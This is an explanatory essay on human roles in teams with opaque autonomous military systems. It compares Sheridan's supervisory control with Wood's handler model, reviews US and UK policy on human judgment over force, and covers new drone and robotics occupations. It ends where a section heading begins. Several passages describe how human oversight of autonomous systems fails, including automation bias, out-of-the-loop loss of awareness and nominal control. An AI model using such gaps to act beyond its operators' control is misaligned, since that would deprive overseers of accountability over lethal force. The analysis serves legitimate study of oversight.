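# Supervisors and handlers: human roles in teams with opaque autonomous military systems

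## What makes a military system opaque, and what its operator must decide

Some military systems find, rank or attack targets by processes that their users cannot follow. Those users still decide when to switch a system on, watch it run, stop it if they can, and answer afterwards for what it did. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what the user's job should be and what training it requires.

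Most of the argument concerns autonomous weapon systems. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Wood (2024) notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that the International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same test. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the American categories depend mainly on the operator's part in choosing and attacking a target, and much less on how advanced the weapon is.

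Autonomous weapons are decades old by that test. A close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship or base against missiles, tracks approaching objects and classifies them as threats mainly by their speed and heading. An anti-radiation missile steers towards radio signals from radars and jammers. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack radar emitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis of the American rules, counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Most such weapons, Wood observes, contain no artificial intelligence (AI). Their targeting rules are simple enough that their crews could write them on a card, so a weapon can attack on its own while everyone who uses it understands how it picks a target.

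### Opacity, unpredictability and unreliability

A system is opaque when its users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Engineers call this a black box. Wood describes two causes. A program may contain so many interlocking functions that nobody could work through them in practice. Or it may be a neural network, which is trained on examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote, so even its designer cannot fully trace what it has learned.

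A system can be opaque, unpredictable or unreliable without being either of the other two, though people often confuse these properties. A system is unpredictable if its users cannot tell in advance what it will do, and unreliable if it often fails at its task.

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run under a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI pilots fought close-range air battles and reliably outdid human pilots in a number of areas. Wood thinks some of the AI pilots' decisions are almost certainly opaque, but that this matters little because a fight between jets offers few chances to attack the wrong thing. Much of the reassurance in this example therefore comes from the setting.

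Wood illustrates unpredictability with a case from Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. A drone flies into a network of tunnels to map it. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable, the people who send it cannot know in advance what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier on that mission, and even of a simple program in which every input has exactly one output. An operator needs a conditional prediction of what the system will do if it meets a given kind of situation.

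A system can be unreliable even when people understand how it works and can predict what it will do. For example, a missile might home on radar signals and keep no record of where they came from. If the crew switch off the radar, the missile misses. Anyone can understand the mechanism and predict the miss, but the missile will still fail most of the time against crews who know to do this.

An opaque system can be both predictable and reliable, but its users can predict its behavior only from its record, which covers only the conditions it has already encountered. If they knew the rule it follows, they could also work out what it would do in a situation nobody has tried. Wood grants that no training set can include every scene from every angle in every kind of weather, so a trained system will nearly always be able to surprise its users, even if it learns nothing new once in service.

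Writers disagree about whether operators need more than good predictions of what a system will do. Wood argues that, for simple autonomous weapons, ethics and law require a soldier to know only when the weapon works and when it does not. Holland Michel argues that military AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, raises a related legal problem. The law of war requires attackers to discriminate between military targets and civilians, and it is an open question whether a process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. The US Department of Defense asks for technology that is "explainable by relevant personnel", but does not specify that they must include the operator.

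Wood is wary of relying on software that explains its own outputs to make systems less opaque, and cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. An image-recognition program produced heat maps showing which parts of a photograph of a dog had counted towards each possible label. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked very similar. A user who saw only the husky map would probably have found it convincing.

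### Where the person stands

Human-machine teaming is the way an armed force trains, organises and connects people and a machine to carry out a task together. In *What, Why and When?*, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) reserve the word "team" for a machine that shares its human partner's picture of the situation and trades tasks with them as events change. They consider most current systems nearer to tools. The broader definition is more useful for asking what the person's job should be, because it includes even a marine with a rifle.

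People most often describe that job by its position relative to a decision "loop". A person in the loop must approve each engagement. A person on the loop can veto an engagement that will otherwise go ahead, and a person off the loop has no part in it after the system is activated. The position is often a choice. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target. Officials also use the phrases loosely. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that a human has "always been in the loop" under the 2023 directive, but that directive sets out how senior officials may approve weapons that need no human consent for each attack.

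A decision-support system recommends targets or actions but does not itself release a weapon. One example is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which flags objects of interest in surveillance footage. A person formally makes every decision to strike, but if the software is opaque, that person may be approving a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right and that the definitions should cover it.

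Situation awareness is an operator's current understanding of the environment and of what the system is doing. An operator can lose one without the other. She may know the terrain well, for example, but lose track of which mode the machine is in. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes simulations in which a robotic mule accompanied a squad on foot. People in these simulations understood the robot best when it displayed its intent, its logic and the likely outcome.

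Meaningful human control is the disputed requirement that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, the use of force to be responsible for it. American policy speaks instead of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Just Security recounts that US diplomats in 2016 described this wording as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the circumstances. Both phrases are now under negotiation:

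- On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update of the 2023 directive. A week later the US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision curtailed operators' judgment over force.
- The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a law that would give the American phrase more content, by requiring among other things that human operators be able to supervise such systems, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.
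- Governments at United Nations talks in November 2026 agreed only to keep talking and left open whether any future rules would bind them, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

### Relying too much and relying too little

Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in the current conditions. A well-calibrated operator might rely heavily on a system in a desert at noon but very little in a town at dusk, if the system is less reliable there. Experimenters have formal measures of this match.

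The operator can rely on a system too little or too much. Relying too little means ignoring good advice or leaving a capable system unused. Relying too much often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the machine does not flag. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment with 25 pilots that found both forms of this bias. The pilots overlooked 55 percent of the automation's failures when no alert drew attention to them. When a false alarm announced an engine fire, all of them shut the engine down, although the other engine readings were normal. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice failures, so long familiarity with a machine may not be enough to keep an operator alert.

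Opacity plausibly makes operators more likely both to trust a system too much and to trust it too little. Konaev and colleagues cite studies in which operators became more willing to accept a machine's answer without question as the factors behind it became harder to disentangle. They also report that people tend to start with high expectations of intelligent machines and then, after an error, lose more trust than the error warrants. Much of this research used older automation that followed scripted rules, and Konaev and colleagues say the effect of newer learning systems is hard to predict.

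Operators are likely to trust an opaque system too much or too little, because they cannot tell why it fails. When a homing missile misses because the radar it was tracking stopped transmitting, its crew learn exactly when to distrust it and can keep using it in other conditions. When a neural network mistakes a tractor for a tank, nobody in the unit can tell whether the cause was the light, the angle, the mud on the tractor or something no human would think of. The operator then has little basis for any response between dismissing the error as a fluke and abandoning the system.

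### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a lieutenant has a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike and then dives on it. A neural network picks out armoured vehicles from the camera image. Twenty minutes ago a reconnaissance flight saw a column of enemy tanks in a valley. Before she activates the munition she has to decide:

- whether the network has a good record against this kind of target in this terrain, light and weather;
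- where the munition may search and for how long;
- who else may be in the valley, and what a wrong identification would cost;
- whether she will approve each attack, keep only a veto, or let the munition go without either;
- what she would have to see, or stop seeing, to call the attack off.

Such decisions make up prior control, which people exercise before activation by setting limits on target type, area, time and behaviour. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that fit the operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from her. An operator who is off the loop has no other control over a munition that stays within its limits.

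Once the munition is flying, the operator must judge whether it is behaving as she expected and whether the valley still matches her plan. Suppose the column has scattered and the munition now marks a single vehicle under trees two kilometres away. She must judge whether her decision to attack the column also covers this vehicle. Just Security discusses a similar case involving a swarm of drones and finds the American rules unclear. On her screen she sees a grey shape that the network classifies as a tank, but she cannot find out why. She can trust her eyes or the machine. If she hesitates, the vehicle is spared if she is in the loop, because the attack needs her approval, but the attack proceeds if she is on the loop, because she has not stopped it.

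On 2 April 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system in Iraq misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready". This was an order to prepare, but it became a decision to fire because the system was already in automatic mode. Konaev and colleagues recount that the system fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot.

Afterwards the lieutenant has to establish what the munition hit and whether she had meant it to. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If something went wrong, she must help find the cause, and the department's list of possible causes includes human error, coding mistakes, jamming and decoys. These are hard to tell apart in an opaque system, so her last decision,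 whether to fly the munition again tomorrow and within what limits, is hard too. She also answers for the result. The Pentagon says, in the statement NOTUS quotes, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

The lieutenant could fill either of two proposed roles, supervisor or handler. A supervisor sets an automated system's goals, monitors it and intervenes when it goes wrong. A handler, like a soldier with a working dog, takes part in the system's training, learns its behaviour through long use, decides when to release it and answers for the result. Either may have to work in high-tempo operations, where decisions are too frequent or too urgent for a person to examine each one. Which role would let the lieutenant decide well when she cannot understand the machine and has only seconds?

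## The supervisor in control theory and in military rules

The supervisor's role comes from control engineering. In the 1960s and 1970s, Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors studied how people could operate machines at a distance, for instance under the sea, and proposed that the person direct the machine instead of steering it. Sheridan called this arrangement supervisory control. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), a review that takes most of its cases from defence, quotes his strictest definition of it. One or more people intermittently set subgoals for a computer, which pursues each one by itself. It acts through motors or other actuators, senses the result, corrects its action and repeats. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and they say the computer "closes" the loop because nobody has to relay the sensor's reading to the motor. The person stays outside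 the loop, occasionally sending commands and receiving reports, and watches in between.

Someone sets a household thermostat to 20 degrees, it switches the boiler on and off, and usually nobody thinks about it again until the room is cold.

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five steps:

1. Plan, before the machine starts, what it should do and how.
2. Teach the computer the plan, usually by programming it.
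3. Monitor the automatic action, to see that it follows the plan and to detect failures.
4. Intervene, either by taking over once the machine has reached its goal or by interrupting it in an emergency and giving it a new one.
5. Learn from the experience, to do better next time.

For the lieutenant with the loitering munition, planning means choosing the valley and the time limit, and teaching means entering them into the munition's software. But opacity makes the second step, teaching, less effective. Sheridan's supervisor knows what the computer should be doing because she taught it the plan. The lieutenant can tell the munition where to search, but other people trained it to recognize tanks, probably long before and with pictures she has never seen. She can check its flight path against her plan, but she can check its classifications only with her own eyes. The fifth step, learning, suffers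 too, because she can find out that the network was wrong without finding out why.

### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank also ranked how much of a job a computer does, on a scale of 1 to 10. At level 1 the human does everything before handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to tell anyone.

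The Phalanx, a close-in defensive gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, illustrates the middle of the scale. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a person normally controls the gun directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can track. The table gives hypothetical examples of how a gun of this kind would work at four of the levels, not the Phalanx's actual settings.

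| Level | Sheridan and Verplank's description, in short | What would happen on the ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The computer suggests an option, which the human need not follow | The screen marks one missile as most urgent, and the operator aims and fires at whichever she chooses |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The gun aims at the missile and waits for her to press a button |
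| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | The gun signals that it will fire, and fires unless she stops it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then reports | The gun fires, and the screen lists what it fired at |

The operator is in the loop at level 5, on it at level 6, and off it at level 7. The difference between levels 6 and 7 depends on the words "plenty of time". If a missile is four seconds from the ship, a gun that nominally works at level 6 is, with no change to its settings, working at level 7 in practice.

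A single number also may not show how people and machines share a job. The same gun might detect and track missiles at level 7 but fire at level 5. The operator would then approve each shot using detection and tracking data she had no part in producing.

According to Tsamados and colleagues, Sheridan later described the scale as a rudimentary way to think about machines and human roles, and said he had not meant it as a guideline. Organisations including the US Army used it anyway. Nobody has produced proper guidance on which level suits which situation, and several human-factors researchers have complained that the scale lacks empirical validation. One of them, David Kaber, adds that it leaves out moral responsibility and changes of level during an operation. The omission of level changes matters for the Phalanx, because the operator's main decision may be when to change the level.

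### Where supervision fails

Tsamados and colleagues argue that supervisory control has four weaknesses, and that AI makes them worse. The best-documented weakness is that people who only watch a machine lose situation awareness. An operator with little to do gets out of practice, becomes less sensitive to the signals that matter and grows complacent. When the machine fails, often in conditions its designers did not foresee, she has to take over without knowing what state it is in. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

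In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of an Air France flight from Rio to Paris, operators could not work out what had failed or fix it. After an investigation of the Patriot air-defence system, the US Army admitted that its operators commonly lost situation awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. Because nobody investigates uneventful shifts, such cases show how badly supervision can go but not how often it works.

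In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of problem one of the "ironies of automation": the person's remaining job gets harder as the machine becomes more capable. When organisations see operators intervening late or badly, they often add more automation, which gives the operators even less practice.

Supervision also depends on deciding beforehand which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine. A small change in the surroundings can make that division wrong, and the operator then has to notice the change or get a warning. Car engineers specify the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. As a remedy, Siebert and colleagues, whose work Tsamados and colleagues discuss, propose extending such a specification to cover moral responsibility, so that a responsible person has to step in whenever the conditions no longer hold. The lieutenant's list might include daylight, open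 ground and no report of civilians within a kilometre. It would help her only with changes that its writers had thought of, and Tsamados and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete list for a complex environment.

The longer a system performs well, the more its operators trust it, and some come to see its output as more objective than their own judgment. Operators are therefore likely to be least watchful after a long run of success. This is a problem for handlers as well as supervisors, since handlers also rely on a system because of its record.

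The last weakness concerns what supervisors look for. Tsamados and colleagues distinguish performance control, in which a person corrects or replaces a malfunctioning system, from socio-legal control, in which a person recognises that the situation calls for a legal or moral decision the system cannot make. Suppose the munition correctly identifies a tank whose crew are climbing out with their hands up. Nothing has malfunctioned, so a supervisor watching for faults has no reason to act, yet she ought to call off the attack. The two kinds of control can also conflict, because a legal doubt may require her to stop a system that is working well. Tsamados and colleagues find that existing approaches prioritise performance over managing legal and social risk, which is harder to define in practice.

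Part of their argument applies only to foundation models, which are large models that are trained on vast datasets, can do many different tasks, and may respond differently to the same input. They argue that such a model processes too much data too quickly for a person to follow, cannot reliably identify its own limits, and behaves so variably that an operator may not know what abnormal behaviour would look like. They also cite research suggesting that people who lose their sense of control over an outcome feel less responsible for it. These points apply directly to a decision-support system built around a language model. They apply less to a munition's image classifier, which does one narrow job and can be built to give the same answer to the same picture, although the operator cannot see its reasons either.

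### Collaborative control, and a defence of supervision

Tsamados and colleagues propose that people and AI systems share control as members of a team. They describe supervision as "negative control", because the supervisor acts only to correct the system when something goes wrong. In "positive control", the person contributes throughout to what the system does, and the two exchange tasks as conditions change. They use "teaming" only for positive control.

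Their version has four requirements. The partners need a shared understanding of the task, of each other's roles and of each other's limits. They need to tell each other about malfunctions, doubts and intentions. Each must be able to commit to a course of action, so that the other can predict its actions and notice any departure. They also need conventions, which they build by working together repeatedly.

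In the valley, the munition might signal low confidence in its identification of the vehicle under the trees. The lieutenant could then take over the identification and leave the flying to the munition. The munition might also commit to circling for two more minutes. If it dived before then, she would know that it had a fault or that an enemy had interfered with it.

No one has shown that such a team would control a weapon better than a supervisor does. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review by O'Neill and colleagues of 76 empirical studies of teaming, most of them done in laboratories with simulations and computer games. In one widely used simulation, three teammates act as pilot, navigator and photographer for a drone that must photograph a series of points. Most studies are also too short to show much about conventions that take months to form. Researchers have mostly studied whether teams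 perform better, not whether people control them better, and they lack clear measures of whether a team behaves lawfully.

Opacity is a problem here too. Tsamados and colleagues call shared understanding arguably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, because people cannot interpret or predict them well. Calling the munition a teammate will not help the lieutenant understand why the network labels a shape a tank.

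Defenders of supervision can cite concessions by Tsamados and colleagues, who accept that correcting a system when it goes wrong is sufficient at lower levels of autonomy, and even for AI that is not based on foundation models. They also note that simplifying the system or the place where it works makes surprises less likely. A gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a ship works in such a place, and a munition over an empty desert might too. Tsamados and colleagues expect that supervision could become the main approach again if researchers turn to models that are easier to explain and predict.

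The defender can also object to the term "negative control". Two of Sheridan's five steps, planning and teaching, come before anything can go wrong, and the fifth comes after the job is over. A supervisor who does all five has considerable influence over the system's behaviour. Teaming doesn't remove the need for a supervisor either. One definition of teaming, from Madni and Madni and quoted by Tsamados and colleagues, requires that the human be able to intervene in the machine's work at several levels and revise its goals, which is a large part of what a supervisor does.

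The Army also admitted that the Patriot lacked training standards and that its procedures for autonomous operation were unclear. An army can fix both problems and still keep its supervisors. Passing tasks back and forth during an engagement may also make it harder for investigators to establish who decided what.

The defence is weakest on attention, because a supervisor has to stay alert to a machine that seldom fails, and better procedures do not obviously make that easier. Tsamados and colleagues consider whether extensive training could keep operators' trust at the right level, but they say that such solutions have yet to be established.

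### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons use the language of supervision, but they do not assign all five of Sheridan's steps to any one person. As far as is publicly known, the current text is still the directive of 25 January 2023. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set an early September deadline for updating it, but no published revision had been found by early December.

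The directive places few duties on operators personally. The Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Most of the other requirements are for the people who build the weapon or prepare others to use it:

- Designers must make the controls readily understandable to trained operators, by showing clearly, for example, which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. They must also provide feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
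- The military departments must certify that operators have had training in the system's capabilities and in how to use it lawfully. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and where it fails, including when an enemy tries to defeat it.
- The senior commanders who run operations must use each system in ways that match its design, testing and approval and the training of its operators, and must build it into their mission plans.

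The directive thus spreads the supervisor's job across an organisation. Commanders plan, engineers teach the system, and operators monitor and intervene. Learning falls largely to testers and programme staff, who collect data once the weapon is in service and watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. This arrangement may suit an opaque weapon, since a test team can find patterns of failure that one operator would never see. But the operator then depends on other people to tell her what they have learned.

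The department also requires officials to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. An update may remove a fault but also make an operator's experience with the old version a less reliable guide to how the weapon behaves. Only a substantial change to the algorithms, mission, targets or environment requires a new senior review.

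### Operator-supervised weapons

The department defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system as one designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition does not specify how many weapons one operator may watch, how much warning she must get or what else she may be doing at the time.

A weapon classed as operator-supervised can avoid an extra layer of review. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the requirement for urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they attack only equipment, not people, and do so to defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption also covers networked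 weapons that defend a base from another location and weapons that protect deployed drones.

The Defense Department asks for less review of supervised weapons in situations where the supervisor has the least time to act. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, thinks ordinary review is sufficient for these defensive systems, some of which have existed for decades. That is reasonable for a gun like the Phalanx, but the limits on what and where it attacks may contribute more to its safety than the operator's veto.

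The lieutenant's munition would not qualify, because she is attacking. Its classification would depend on how its designers meant it to choose targets. If it could engage only the column she had selected, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon, and the senior review would not apply. If it could select and attack any tank of a certain model in the valley, it would be autonomous, because the department does not count a type of target as a "specific target group". Giving her a veto over the autonomous version would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need senior approval.

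### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

The department requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define the phrase. Horowitz takes it to mean that an informed person must make a decision before any use of force, so that someone is accountable and the force is lawful. He stresses that the directive does not require a human in the loop, and he would drop all "loop" terms because they suggest continuous oversight that even many conventional weapons lack.

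His examples show how little supervision this reading can involve. One person authorises the use of the Phalanx gun to protect the ship, and another switches it to automatic. He then imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications have failed. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. In a harder case, uncrewed aircraft on an authorised mission identify enemy bombers and fire at them, and the commander who sent them answers for the result. People plan and authorise the use of the missile and the aircraft, but nobody needs to carry out Sheridan's third and fourth steps, monitoring and intervening, so all the human judgment can come before activation, as prior control.

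Horowitz helped make the policy and wants the Pentagon to adopt such weapons faster, so his reading is informed but not neutral. His reading fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, which does not require an operator to be able to override it. It fits less easily with one of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats. That principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A missile that nobody can override would presumably have to meet it by breaking off its attack on its own, and the directive does not explain how a reviewer should judge this.

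The phrase also does not specify how well the person exercising judgment must understand the weapon. Suppose two lieutenants launch the same munition. One has studied its failures in forest and haze, while the other knows only that the manual approves it for use against armour. Both have made a decision before the use of force. The training rules favour the first lieutenant, but the department sets no minimum for understanding. Tsamados and colleagues similarly complain that advocates of meaningful human control have not specified how much technical understanding or training an operator needs.

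The 2023 rewrite changed little of this. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and noted that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator". The change probably has little practical effect, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

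### Britain's wording

On paper, British policy goes further than the American directive. The United Kingdom opposes the creation and use of weapons that would operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", as quoted in Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The Ministry of Defence also wants a clear and consistent account of how people control each AI system and of the limits of that control. The American directive prohibits no category of autonomous weapon, as Horowitz points out, and American officials have consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control".

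The difference may be smaller in practice. The British ministry lets the level of control vary with the context and the system, much as the Pentagon lets the "appropriate" level vary. Human involvement "throughout their lifecycle" can include choosing training data, testing, and setting limits before a mission, so a British operator need not have a veto over each attack either.

Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British government's defence laboratory but do not speak for the ministry, offer a more usable test. It comes from a NATO research team and divides human control into six factors, each a matter of degree: how freely the person can choose among courses of action, how far she can change what the system does, how much time she has to do so, how well she understands the situation, how well she understands the system, and how well she can predict its behaviour in different circumstances.

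The lieutenant's results on this test are mixed. She understands the valley fairly well and can change the munition's search area, but she has only seconds to stop an attack and little understanding of why the network selected the target. The NATO team set no pass mark, but its questions show why describing operators as in, on or off the loop is a poor summary of their control, since two operators with the same veto could give very different answers.

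Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy, though she has too little time, understanding or power to affect the outcome. They add that live supervision is sometimes impossible because an enemy has cut communications, the response must be faster than a person can manage, or there are too many systems or too much information for one person. In such cases, they think limits set beforehand may be the only feasible control.

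### The jobs that armed forces are creating

American forces are now training specialists in robots and drones. Published accounts of their courses and duties indicate which role each job most resembles, although units in combat may use these specialists differently.

The Army's new drone specialists, known by the code 15X, are mostly pilots and mechanics. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, reports that about 250 had graduated by the end of August 2026, and that the officer in charge expected to have trained 770 by the end of the year. In 15 weeks they learn to assemble, repair and fly small, medium and large drones by day and night, including against an opposing force. The officer compared the task to teaching a soldier to shoot 30 weapons instead of one rifle. Instructors adjust the course for every class because the technology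 changes quickly.

The Army's 15X soldiers, who repair and fly drones, are neither supervisors nor handlers. A soldier who flies a drone by hand does the control work that Sheridan's supervisor leaves to the machine. This work gives the 15X soldiers some of a handler's practical knowledge, but a handler needs long experience of one system, and the Army wants a "jack of all trades" who can pick up new equipment.

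The robotics technician, code 390A, is chiefly an adviser. The first ten, all warrant officers in Army special operations forces, graduated in October 2026 after a 19-week course in which they wrote code, built AI skills and worked with ground robots, drones and electronic-warfare equipment. According to *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026), they will advise commanders at group and brigade level on using robots in operations and training. The U.S. Army's *Forging Overmatch* also makes them responsible for planning and synchronising the use of robots across a formation. Planning is also the supervisor's first step, but the job as described does not include watching or stopping a particular weapon. A 390A might, however, tell the lieutenant that her munition performs poorly in haze.

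In February 2026 the U.S. Army ran a three-week pilot course at Fort Benning for officers and sergeants who will lead units with robots. The Army's *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems* describes exercises in which students play the commander of an armoured company with robots attached, then discuss leadership and ethics. The students practise a supervisor's planning without controlling the robots directly.

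The Navy started earlier, in February 2024, when it created a robotics warfare rating (an enlisted occupation) with a pool of sailors that it called "small and selective" (Correll, 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*). The rating by itself does not make sailors supervisors or handlers. A separate occupation could keep them working with robots for years, which a handler would need, but they would become handlers only if they also stayed with the same system.

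An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that as drones take over navigation and target recognition, soldiers are moving from flying single aircraft to supervising autonomous systems, checking AI recommendations and managing networks. Soldiers who did this would be supervisors in Sheridan's sense, but much of the 15X course is still spent on flying.

Pilots who work with uncrewed combat aircraft are also close to being supervisors. According to Horowitz, the US Air Force is developing "collaborative combat aircraft" that handle much of their own flight while a human pilot flying with them oversees any use of force. The pilot would supervise with only part of her attention, because she also has to fly her own aircraft and perhaps avoid an enemy. If later versions attack on a commander's prior authorisation, as Horowitz imagines, the pilot may not supervise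 the attack at all.

Little detail about operators has so far emerged from the largest reorganisation. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. He also promised new frameworks for occupational specialties in each military department, to give career paths to "a new generation of autonomous warfighters", according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command.

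An internal memo of 30 November gave the Autonomous Warfare Command until 1 October 2027 to reach its first operating capability and set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the approved mission, which concerns building and sustaining affordable unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange". The mission does not describe what operators will do, so the command cannot yet be matched to either role.

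Hegseth wants operators to work with engineers and entrepreneurs to develop equipment in fast cycles of adaptation. Soldiers might then help to shape a system before they use it, as a handler takes part in an animal's training. But if engineers keep changing the system, operators may never use one version long enough to know it well.

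## The handler: the argument from working animals

Sheridan's supervisor checks a machine against a plan. Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on military technology, thinks people in charge of opaque systems need the kind of familiarity a soldier has with a combat assault dog. He sketched the idea towards the end of a 2024 article on explainable AI and developed it into a full proposal in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), arguing that armed forces should stop calling people the "users" of such systems and train them as handlers.

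The comparison with animals is older than the proposal. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, the legal scholar Crootof (2018) mentions that Heather Roff and David Danks had discussed "AWS liaisons", who would work with autonomous weapons much as handlers work with animals. Wood adds a description of the job, which runs from the design of a system to its repair.

### Five steps from opacity to the handler

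Wood's argument can be set out as five steps:

1. Armed forces will use AI systems that nobody fully understands, and software that explains its own outputs will not solve this problem.
2. People can trust things they cannot see into, since they already trust other people and dogs.
3. Long familiarity lets a person predict how a system will behave and sense when something is wrong, even if she cannot say how she knows.
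4. Someone who cannot be sure what a system will do is not using it as she would use a hammer. She is handling something that may act against her wishes.
5. Armed forces should therefore give such a system a handler, who knows it well, decides whether to release it and answers for the result.

For the first step, Wood follows the computer scientist Pei Wang in defining AI as the capacity to adapt to an environment while short of knowledge and resources. Armies are always short of both, so Wood expects them to keep building such systems, which he thinks will become harder to understand as they improve. The lieutenant's munition adapts only in a weak sense, since its network can classify unfamiliar views of tanks but doesn't learn in service. Wood limited his 2024 argument to systems like this. If the munition did keep learning, its handler's knowledge of it would gradually become outdated.

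The second step is true, but it shows only that people can trust something opaque, and Wood needs to show that their trust will be well calibrated. People also have ways of predicting one another that they lack with machines. Crootof points out that training in the law of war relies on much that recruits already have, including common sense and the basic morality that people acquire by growing up in a society. A soldier who has never seen anyone surrender by waving a shirt will probably work out what it means, but the lieutenant cannot assume that a network will interpret the gesture correctly if nothing like it was in the training data.

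The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Wood illustrates with his own dog, Buddy. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including sniffing because there might be food, sniffing because Buddy knows there is food, and sniffing for something disgusting to roll in. Each calls for a different response, and some require using the leash. Wood could write down for a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster and more frantically when he knows food is near, but the stranger would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" An animal psychologist may know far more than Wood about why dogs sniff and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do. Wood believes that pilots and tank crews develop a similar feel for their vehicles.

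The example is persuasive partly because a dog's behaviour reveals so much. Buddy's pace changes before he does anything wrong, and Wood finds out several times a day whether he read the signs correctly. The lieutenant sees a grey shape with a label. She might be able to learn signs too, such as a label that flickers between "tank" and "truck", but somebody would have to show that they tend to come before errors. The munition also destroys itself when it attacks, so her familiarity would have to come from tests, simulations and other copies running the same software.

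Wood has qualified this step himself. In 2024 he wrote that handlers may be "extremely reliable predictors" of what their animals do, but in a footnote to the 2026 article he grants that trust born of familiarity may not translate directly into predictability, and that a person also needs some technical knowledge. He adds that pet owners are not always the better predictors, though they can still tell when something is "off". This concession is substantial because a handler who senses that something is off can stop an attack, but she has to predict what the munition will do to decide whether to release it. Researchers have measured how well working-dog handlers judge their dogs, so this part of the argument need not depend on anecdotes.

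### Four kinds of trust

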